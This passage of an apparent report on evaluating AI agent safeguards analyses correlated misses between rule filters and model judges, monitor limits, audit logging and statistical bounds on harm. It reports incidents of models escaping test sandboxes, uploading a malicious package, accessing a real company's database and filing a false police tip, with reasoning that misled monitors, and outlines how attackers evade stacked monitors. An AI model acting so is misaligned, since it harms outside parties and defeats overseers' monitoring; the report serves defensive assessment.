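Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The evidence is that no connection showed up, which is weaker.

Before collecting the Claude verdicts again, Yang set a test based on the odds ratio, which measures how much a miss by one safeguard raises the odds of a miss by the other. The ratio is 1 if the misses are unrelated. To pass, a pair's ratio had to lie between one half and two, with a margin for chance. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed, but three had too little data to pass even if the ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which Yang discarded because a pair of judges that plainly failed together also passed it.

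With only seven joint misses, the true joint miss rate for the rules and Opus could be from about 0.5 to 2.6 percent. A cautious approver should use 2.6 percent, which is almost twice the rate expected if the two failed independently but still far below the Fréchet upper bound of 10.5 percent.

The result is also less clear outside the pooled data. Within each of the three sets of actions, the rules paired with a judge did better than two judges, but the margins of error overlapped. On 558 risky shell scripts from another team, every safeguard missed most cases, and the pairs that included the rules scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

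Yang's data also don't establish why the judges fail together. Differences in difficulty explain 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. The rest might come from something the models share, such as similar training, or from difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

### What the rule layer contributed

The rules made different errors from the judges. Determinism, the property people usually value rules for, is one possible reason. The rules are also hand-written, match patterns in the text without interpreting it, and share no training data with any model. Yang compared regular expressions with chat models and tested nothing in between, so the data can't show which of these differences mattered.

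There is some evidence against determinism as the explanation. Yang ran the DeepSeek judge at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, and it still missed many of the same actions as the other judges. This isn't conclusive, because temperature 0 does not make a hosted model fully repeatable. A proper test would compare a fully deterministic judge with an otherwise identical random one to see whose misses overlap less with those of the other judges.

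The claim that the stack misses few harmful actions therefore rests on the rules catching most of what the judge misses. Determinism at most supports this claim, by making the rules' share of the joint count repeatable.

### Shared errors among models

Yang's finding about judges agrees with larger studies of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent expected from random guessing. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

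Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when they had different developers and architectures. So buying from several vendors may bring less diversity as their models improve.

These percentages measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. A monitor that can only allow or block has just one wrong answer for a harmful action, so two such monitors that both err will always agree. The percentages still suggest that different companies' models tend to be misled in similar ways. Kim and colleagues also found that when one model's answers serve as the answer key, less accurate models score too high, because the mistakes they share with that model are marked correct. An assessor who uses a model to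 label test cases may therefore hide the misses that the monitors share with it.

Studies of judging panels point the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The paper calculates how many independent votes the panel is worth from the average correlation *φ* between the judges' errors:

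*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By a similar measure, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. These numbers describe votes, so they are not directly comparable with Yang's results for layers.

### Reading a model's internal state

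A developer might hope to make errors more independent by looking inside the models, since two models could in principle give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim, which corresponds to a joint miss. For two safeguards whose errors have correlation *ρ*,

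joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If errors were independent, the joint rate would equal the product *p*₁*p*₂, so any excess over the product comes from correlation. When the researchers replaced the models' written answers with probes, the joint rate fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The product fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, but the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The probes helped because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Part of the improvement may come from training, since the researchers trained the probes, but not the models' answers, on labelled claims.

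They also compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the joint rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The joint rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an operator gains much more from measuring particular pairs than from mixing families as a rule.

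Measuring joint errors normally requires labeled cases. Gorbett and colleagues found a method that partly avoids this. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have at least one error in common, and the tester doesn't need to know which claim is true. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on the joint error rate. The bound can be far below the true rate, because two models that consistently get the comparison backwards never contradict themselves.

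### When every monitor lacks the same information

Monitors can also fail together because none of them has the information required for the task. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied monitors that check whether an assistant leaks one customer's information to another. For example, when an assistant tells a customer a delivery address, the monitor has to decide whether the address belongs to someone else.

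If the leaked address looks like any other address, nothing in the conversation distinguishes a leak from a correct reply. Xu measures performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of correct replies allowed, so guessing scores 50 percent. For any monitor that sees one conversation,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if leaks and correct replies look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. When TV is 0, a second monitor with the same view can reduce misses only by adding as many false alarms. This limit holds however capable or diverse the monitors are, and it matches Alglave and Cousot's result about guards that can't tell two situations apart.

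At the other extreme, the leaked value is the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type, "O+", given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared the value with a list of possible values scored 100 percent, while nine language models averaged 60.9 percent and the best scored 70 percent.

Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind. The average for the seven models tested with and without this sentence rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. When leaks and correct replies looked alike, the sentence made no difference, as the formula requires. So most of the shortfall came from a missing instruction, although Xu can't explain the remaining 16 points.

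In the harder case, Xu got the missing information by changing the other customer's data and repeating the request. If the reply changes too, data has leaked.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% (it had to imagine the repeat) |
| The conversation and a real repeat | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The correct value from the records | 68.2% | 100% |

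The monitors needed both the information and a rule for using it. The figures in the last row come from six models, and the other figures come from seven or more.

The strongest models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind those of late 2026, so current monitors may need less instruction. They are still limited by what one conversation reveals. Before buying a monitor from another vendor, an operator should check whether the existing one has instructions on what to check for and access to the relevant records.

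Two judges also failed together in Xu's own work. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of the test, agreeing that one conversation gave no clue to the right answer. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable scenarios. Monitors could exploit that pattern without understanding anything about leaks, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

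### Whether diversity or competence matters more

Gorbett and colleagues' results favour competence over independence, because accuracy explains nearly all of the probes' advantage. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows that independence helps little without competence. Both monitors in one pair missed the same 190 of the 344 requests they should have flagged (55%), close to the 192 expected if their failures were independent.

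Some of Yang's results favour diversity. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent on the strict count, but the new rules caught nothing that any three of the four judges had all missed. Almost all of the improvement came on cloud actions, and there all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. The crude list of 50 patterns, which misses most harmful actions by itself, caught a few that three judges had all missed.

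The two sets of results are compatible, because

joint miss rate = *p*₁ × (the share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses).

An added monitor is valuable if it catches cases that the existing safeguard misses. Its overall miss rate is a poor guide to this, because it can lower that rate by catching more of the cases already covered. A low correlation between the two safeguards' misses is also a poor guide, because a monitor that misses nearly everything may have one.

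Improving a safeguard can even make its remaining failures more like those of other safeguards. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs that developers debug separately, which become more reliable but may be left with more similar faults. Similarly, the cloud rules removed misses that the judges didn't share, so a larger proportion of the remaining misses were shared. This didn't make the stack worse, but the money spent on those rules added no protection against these actions.

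A fair comparison must also hold the false alarm rate constant. Another pair in the safety-monitor study missed 108 of the 344 requests when each monitor raised false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests, but the pair's combined false alarm rate was 1.8 percent. With thresholds that kept the combined rate to 1 percent, the pair missed 163. Part of the apparent benefit of a second monitor may therefore come from blocking more requests, which the operator could also do by making the first monitor stricter.

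### Attackers who look for the shared gap

Nobody adapted the actions in Yang's study to get past the stack. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then add text to get the judge to approve it. Low overlap in their failures on ordinary cases offers little protection against this. Similarly, one proof defeated both Lean and Nanoda even though their faults were separate.

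Miss rates measured under one attack may not hold under another. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. A guard model let through 3 percent of one kind of attack, but 19 percent when another model rewrote the prompts, even with about a thirtieth of the budget. Wherever they had enough data to compare, the full stack let through more attacks than they had calculated from the separate safeguards. In one test it also refused 83 percent of harmless requests, compared with a calculated 60 percent. Claims about how well a stack resists attackers should therefore be tested by attacking the whole stack as it will run.

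*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) tested monitors that approve transactions while an attacker tries to persuade them. No way of combining the verdicts of a pool of twelve language models both stopped the fraud and kept approving legitimate requests under every attack. The pool needed a monitor that didn't rely on the attacker's text, and a rule engine that checked the company's own business records met that need for all the attacks tested. The paper derives that three such monitors, each using a separate record, are needed if the attacker can also forge one record.

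AgentTrust's rules are also deterministic, but they would not do the same job because they check the text of the action, which the attacker writes. A claim about persuasion or forged requests rests on at least one safeguard using information the attacker can't change.

### How many shared cases an assessor needs

The rate at which two safeguards both miss a harmful case is smaller than either safeguard's own miss rate, so it takes more cases to measure. If there are no joint misses in *n* representative harmful cases, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the true joint rate is below about 3/*n*. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore needs about 300 cases with no joint misses, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby object to claiming the full product of two small failure rates because supporting that claim would take so many cases.

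A single overall correlation figure may also hide a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and check software, recommends measuring the correlation separately for each class of fault. A checker might be independent of the model that wrote the program on memory errors but share its mistakes about who is authorised to do what. The paper also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. For a stack of monitors, that means keeping a set of labelled harmful cases out of tuning and rerunning every safeguard on it before an update goes live.

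## Audit: checking that records are read in time

Auditability is hard to test because people use the word to mean four things. The table applies each meaning to the airline's check on cancellations.

| What "auditable" may mean | In the airline example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the code | An engineer reads the lines that refuse a cancellation | The check follows its specification |
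| The safeguard explains its decisions | A refusal names the rule and the flight that triggered it | A customer can contest a wrong refusal |
| The system records actions | A log lists who cancelled which ticket, and when | The airline can establish who was responsible |
| Someone examines the record | A clerk reads each day's cancellations | The airline notices wrong cancellations within a day |

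A vendor who offers readable code or a full log has not yet supported a claim about detection, because that also requires a reader.

Explanations written by a language model need particular care. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote, based on its models' written reasoning, that they had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that tested this explanation for Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as such about 1 percent of the time.

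The researchers also replayed part of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. So what the model wrote about its situation did not explain what it did, and Anthropic concedes that its July claims about the models' beliefs were too strong. A rule-based filter doesn't have this problem, because the rule that matched is the reason for the refusal.

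### When review can prevent harm

A record can support a claim about prevention only if someone reads it and acts before the harm. Suppose a warning sign appears in the log, a reviewer reaches it after a time *r*, and stopping the agent takes a further time *a*. If the harm would follow the sign after a time *h*, review prevents it only when

*r* + *a* < *h*.

Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, but it did not succeed until about action 1,400 of 1,881. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Even if this run took only 10 hours, about seven hours passed between the decision and the publication, assuming evenly spaced actions. A reviewer following the log live could have ended the run in time. A reviewer who checked the log once a day and needed an hour to act would have had to see the decision within six hours, a 25 percent chance (6/24).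 Anthropic's actual review began after the package had run on 15 systems.

For an action that does harm at once, *h* is zero, so the system has to hold the action until someone approves it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which controls must act before the action, including whether the harm is hard to undo, whether the system can observe what it needs in advance, and whether the rule is precise. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, orders above 5,000 euros wait for human approval. Periodic audits check whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, since no precise rule captures fairness.

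### The review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began the search on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs. In the most serious, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic notified the affected organisations from 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

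The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for between 85 days (if they occurred on 30 April) and 114 days (if they occurred on 1 April). The search took about a day, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone looked.

The review also missed an incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It included an attack that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January. The attack had gone undiscovered for at least 182 days.

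Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

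The office of US Rep. Casar asked in a letter which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. An assessor should ask the same of any audit, because the number of records examined, however large, does not show which records the search left out.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade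 logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

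Those 81 days cover both finding the tip and reporting it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic found the tip no earlier than 18 September and told the police less than three weeks later. An assessor should ask for both dates, because slow detection calls for more review, while slow reporting calls for a deadline and someone responsible for meeting it.

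The police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic's call, they found it in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label limited the harm during the time when neither Anthropic nor the police examined their records. A review the same day could not have stopped the submission, but it would have let Anthropic warn the police before an investigator could act on the tip.

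### A log entry that changed an analysis

Records can also show people that they tested something other than what they thought. In Yang's study, the log kept for each call showed that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5. Most of these switches left no other trace.

Yang had decided in advance to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most of a judge's batches, assuming that switches would be rare. That rule would have cut the number of harmful actions with a full set of verdicts from 560 to 279. Yang dropped the rule, kept all the batches and reported each version's results separately.

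The switches were also uneven. The older model judged 79 percent of the harmful actions in the set on cloud systems and related areas, but 32 percent of those in AgentTrust's own benchmark. An apparent difference in how Opus handled the two sets could therefore be a difference between Opus and the older model. Yang therefore rejects a single figure for how strongly Opus and GPT-5.5 fail together across the sets.

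The study's main finding still holds, since Yang detected no tendency for the rules to fail together with either version of Opus. But a reader could not have known that without the log. The older GPT-5.5 verdicts don't record which model answered, so a reader could not detect a switch there or confirm which model was tested.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

A log with no alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that the safeguard wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so there were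 no alerts to investigate.

Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could check them later. It used a model to screen every message people had sent, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that little harm occurred, but it depends on what the model flagged, and the check came too late to support a claim about prevention.

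Counting log entries could have exposed the gap much sooner. If a filter writes one entry for every message it checks, the number of entries should match the number of messages. Here there would have been no entries for millions of messages. The operator can also test every route that users have by sending a harmless message that the filter is built to block, then confirming that it was blocked and logged.

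Proof that a filter ran does not establish that its verdicts were right. Koch makes this point about Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that lets outsiders verify that a guardrail ran.

### Six checks on an audit claim

Suppose an operator claims to find and stop any unauthorised internet access by its agents within a day. An assessor can check six things.

1. **Completeness.** Compare the log with a count from a separate source. If the network equipment registered 10,000 connections and the agents' log contains 9,200, the reviewers cannot find a violation among the missing 800.
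2. **Protection from alteration.** The agent must not be able to edit its own record, as it could with the file in which Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdicts. One common protection adds to each entry *e*ᵢ a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where H is a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. Somebody who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so the operator should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. This does nothing about actions that never entered the log.
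3. **Proof that the safeguard ran.** Ask for the count of messages checked and the results of recent test messages, on every route.
4. **Reviewer.** Mix known violations into the material and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Model reviewers can fail too. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.
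5. **Sampling rate.** Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If *k* runs contain a violation and a reviewer picks a fraction *f* of all runs at random, the chance of picking at least one of the *k* is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For the six runs that the July review found, a 1 percent sample gives 6 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes a sample of about 39 percent, or some 55,000 transcripts. A cheap scan of everything, followed by a careful reading of what it flags, is usually a better use of the same effort.
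6. **Time to action.** Measure from the event until somebody stops the agent. When an OpenAI agent got online in September, an alert went off within minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more.

Koch adds that every control should have a named owner. Otherwise a reviewer may find a violation and have nobody to send it to.

### Translating a model's internal activity

The monitors that missed the Mythos 5 attack relied on an account written by the model under review. Researchers would like a record that the model doesn't write. Anthropic's assessment used two tools that work on a model's internal activations. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of explanation. The other, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

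The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure its environment was simulated than its statements implied. The autoencoder can produce unfounded explanations, and the template lens scores only single words. Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful evidence, but it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience with those.

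Those answers are also unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when told that its answer was private. An auditor would therefore benefit from a tool that doesn't depend on what the model discloses.

Anthropic also warns that results from such tools are sensitive to the details of how researchers set them up and leave more room for interpretation. An assessor therefore has good reason to examine a run more closely if its translation is worrying, but cannot clear a run on a reassuring one alone. A developer who wants to rest a claim on such a tool should first measure its errors, for example by giving a model facts the tester has chosen and counting how often the translation omits them or adds something false. Good results on planted facts may still not carry over to a model that is rationalising an attack.

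### What audits find

Under the removal test, auditability is a supporting property for the claim that sandboxed code cannot reach the internet, because a closed network stays closed even if no one keeps a log. The claim that the operator finds any breach within a day has two carrying properties, that the record is complete and that someone reads it promptly.

The case for auditability is that it finds faults, including unexpected ones, so that people can repair them. The July review led Anthropic to add sandbox checks and monitors that block actions in real time. After the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The discovery about the contractor platforms led it to raise its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February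 from "very low" to "low".

Old records also make good tests for new safeguards. Anthropic ran its new live monitors on the incident transcripts and found that they reliably caught the behaviour. This is a test on known cases, so it has the same weakness as a filter's score on cases its developers have already patched. It is still better evidence than a promise that the problem has been fixed.

Outside events, not routine review, prompted all the searches that found the four break-ins. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had published an account of its own escape, and it came across the missing transcripts because METR needed them. An approver should therefore ask an operator which faults its scheduled reviews have found. If they have found none, the approver can plant a violation and time how long the operator takes to report it.

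## Combining the evidence: a worked assessment

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to answer suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. This example and its numbers are invented, except for the miss rates, which come from Yang's study of rules and model judges.

The agent runs its code in a sandbox with no network connection, and it sends emails and payments through two tools outside the sandbox. A rule gate refuses emails with customer files attached, payments above a cap, and payments to anyone not on an approved list. A model judge then reads each action and refuses it if it looks harmful. An action goes ahead only if both the gate and the judge allow it.

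The manager who has to approve the agent writes down this claim:

> Over the next three months, if the agent's configuration stays the same and nobody attacks it, at most 1.5 in 1,000 of its actions will send customer data to an outsider or pay money the company does not owe.

At 10,000 actions a month, that still allows 15 harmful actions. The company could accept this only if each did little damage, so the manager also wants to know what a stricter claim would require.

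### Two routes to harm

A harmful effect either takes a path that no safeguard checks or gets past the safeguards on a path they do check. So

harm per action ≤ *u* + *h* × *m*,

where *u* is the rate of harm by unguarded paths, *h* is the rate of harmful attempts on guarded paths, and *m* is the joint miss rate of the gate and the judge. The sum is an upper bound because some attempts that get through will fail anyway, such as an email to a dead address.

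For *h*, staff labelled 20,000 actions that the agent had proposed and found 20 harmful ones, or 1 in 1,000. They did this with the safeguards running because, as *What Can Be Enforced?* showed, blocking an action changes what an agent tries next. For *m*, the manager borrows the 1.3 percent that Yang measured for a rule layer and Claude Opus. This is a stopgap until the company has run its own gate and judge on its own harmful cases. Together they give

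*h* × *m* = 0.001 × 0.013 = 1.3 in 100,000.

To estimate *u*, the company used bank records and network equipment to follow 3,000 representative actions, and found no harm through an unguarded path. By the rule of three, derived below, the 95 percent upper bound on *u* is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. With this bound, the total is about 1.013 in 1,000, which is within the claim.

A perfect filter would reduce *m* to zero and lower this total by about 1 percent. Showing that no unguarded path exists would lower it by about 99 percent. Coverage therefore limits what the company can claim. For example, the agent may have a calendar tool that emails invitations to outside guests. If invitations bypass the gate and the judge, customer data in the description field will reach those guests however good the judge is.

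The figures for *h* and *m* are estimates, so the total is not a 95 percent bound. The manager can replace each estimate with its upper bound, about 1.45 in 1,000 for *h* and 2.6 percent for *m*. The total then rises only to 1.04 in 1,000, with at least 85 percent confidence that all three bounds hold at once.

### The rule of three

If each trial independently has probability *p* of harm, the chance that *n* trials all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

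(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 trials it gives 15 percent, and the exact answer is 14 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

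"95 percent confidence" here means that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. The wholesaler's test is very strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, at which 3,000 clean actions would almost never occur. It is weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which they would occur 74 percent of the time.

### What counts as a trial

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the testers would have noticed any harm. Any of these assumptions could be false in the wholesaler's case.

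Suppose the 3,000 actions came from 300 tasks of ten actions each. Actions within a task tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 3,000 separate ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the standard correction:

effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of actions per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 3,000 actions are worth about 1,580, and the bound on *u* rises to 1.9 in 1,000. The claim then fails, and the company needs about 3,800 clean actions to support it. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the clusters directly.

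Results from attacks need even more careful counting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an AI attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's replies, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put its leak rate below 1 in 5,000 if the attacks were independent, but they built on one another. Under Kaur's method, a whole campaign of that kind counts as one trial.

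If none of the 3,000 actions was a calendar invitation, they provide no evidence about the calendar tool. One deliberate attempt to send customer data in an invitation would show whether the safeguard covers it. Assessors should therefore check coverage path by path first, then use the trials to look for paths that nobody thought of.

The testers can check whether they would notice harm by opening an unguarded path in a copy of the system and sending dummy data through it. If the network equipment doesn't register the leak, its clean record is not evidence that no data has leaked.

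### When the filter limits the claim

The table varies the invented numbers. Figures are per 100,000 actions.

| Case | Unguarded, *u* | Guarded, *h* × *m* | Total | Cut from a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 1.3 | 101.3 | 1% |
| Gate and judge overlap as much as possible (*m* = 10.5%) | 100 | 10.5 | 110.5 | 10% |
| 300,000 clean trials instead of 3,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
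| An attacker at work (*h* = 1 in 50, *m* = 50%) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |

In the second case, the gate catches nothing that the judge misses, and the claim still holds. With *h* at 1 in 1,000, the joint miss rate could reach about 50 percent before the total passed 1.5 in 1,000. Either the gate or the judge would be enough alone if its miss rate here matched Yang's, but the company needs at least one of them. A vendor's evidence that the two fail independently would therefore not strengthen this claim.

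The filter becomes the larger problem once the company has good evidence about coverage or harmful attempts become common. At the starting values of *h* and *m*, the two terms are equal after about 230,000 clean trials.

### Why an attacker changes the miss rate

A miss rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. If harmful action *x* makes up a share *w*(*x*) of the cases, and both safeguards miss it with probability *q*(*x*), then

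*m* = Σ *w*(*x*) × *q*(*x*).

The share of each action is fixed in a test set, but an attacker can choose to use only one action that gets through every time. This raises *m* to 100 percent without any change to the safeguards.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90 percent, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of attacks once the attacker could adapt (the table's last row). Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a finite test cannot rule out an adversary who waits until the system has passed before attacking, so monitoring has to continue after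 approval.

The wholesaler's agent reads emails from strangers, so the condition "with nobody attacking it" is doubtful. The manager could add the narrower claim that, even under attack, the agent never pays anyone who is not on the approved list. The gate can enforce this rule exactly, so the claim doesn't depend on *m*. It needs complete mediation, correct code, and a gate and list that the attacker cannot alter. An attacker could still persuade the agent to overpay an approved supplier, up to the cap.

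### Why testing cannot support very low rates

To lower the bound on *u* to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 clean actions. At 10,000 a month that takes two and a half years, during which nobody may change anything that affects the result. A bound of 1 in a million would take 25 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that this difficulty does not come from a poor choice of statistics. They derived the result that a period without failures gives only an even chance of another equally long one. To conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

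Finding and fixing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing exposes the frequent faults first, and rare ones can take extremely long to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

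A good record with earlier products helps less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is 11/12.

In a retrospective, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence. They reject some later writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible, but as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and judges each result correctly.

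Inspection of the design can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the manager has traced every path and is 90 percent confident that none is unguarded. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, assumes the worst about the remaining 10 percent. After *n* clean trials, the probability that *u* exceeds a rate *r* is then at most

0.1(1 − *r*)^*n* / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *r*)^*n*).

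This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.75/*n*. The same 3,000 actions now support a bound of 2.5 in 10,000. Testing alone would take about 12,000 actions to support that bound. But the 90 percent figure is a judgement that needs its own evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both have given a high figure for their test environments just before the discoveries of July 2026.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest extending a claim in stages. The wholesaler could start with 20 suppliers and a low cap, claim only that the first month will go well, and use that month's record to support a claim about the next. Early users bear more of the risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. The low cap helps to ensure that it is.

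### The six properties in this claim

The table applies the removal test to the manager's original claim, the one that excludes attackers.

| Property | Role in this claim | Evidence needed | What would overturn the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Supporting: a random filter can also have a low miss rate | Stored cases get the same verdicts when rerun | A claim that resending a refused request never helps, if nothing limits retries |
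| Formally specified | Supporting: exact rules are easier to check | For each rule, one action it must refuse and one it must allow | A claim that allows no failures, if a proof is the only practical way to support it |
| External to the model | Supporting: it helps stop the agent from altering the safeguards | Attempts from inside to change the gate, the judge and their settings all fail | Evidence that only outside placement can prevent tampering |
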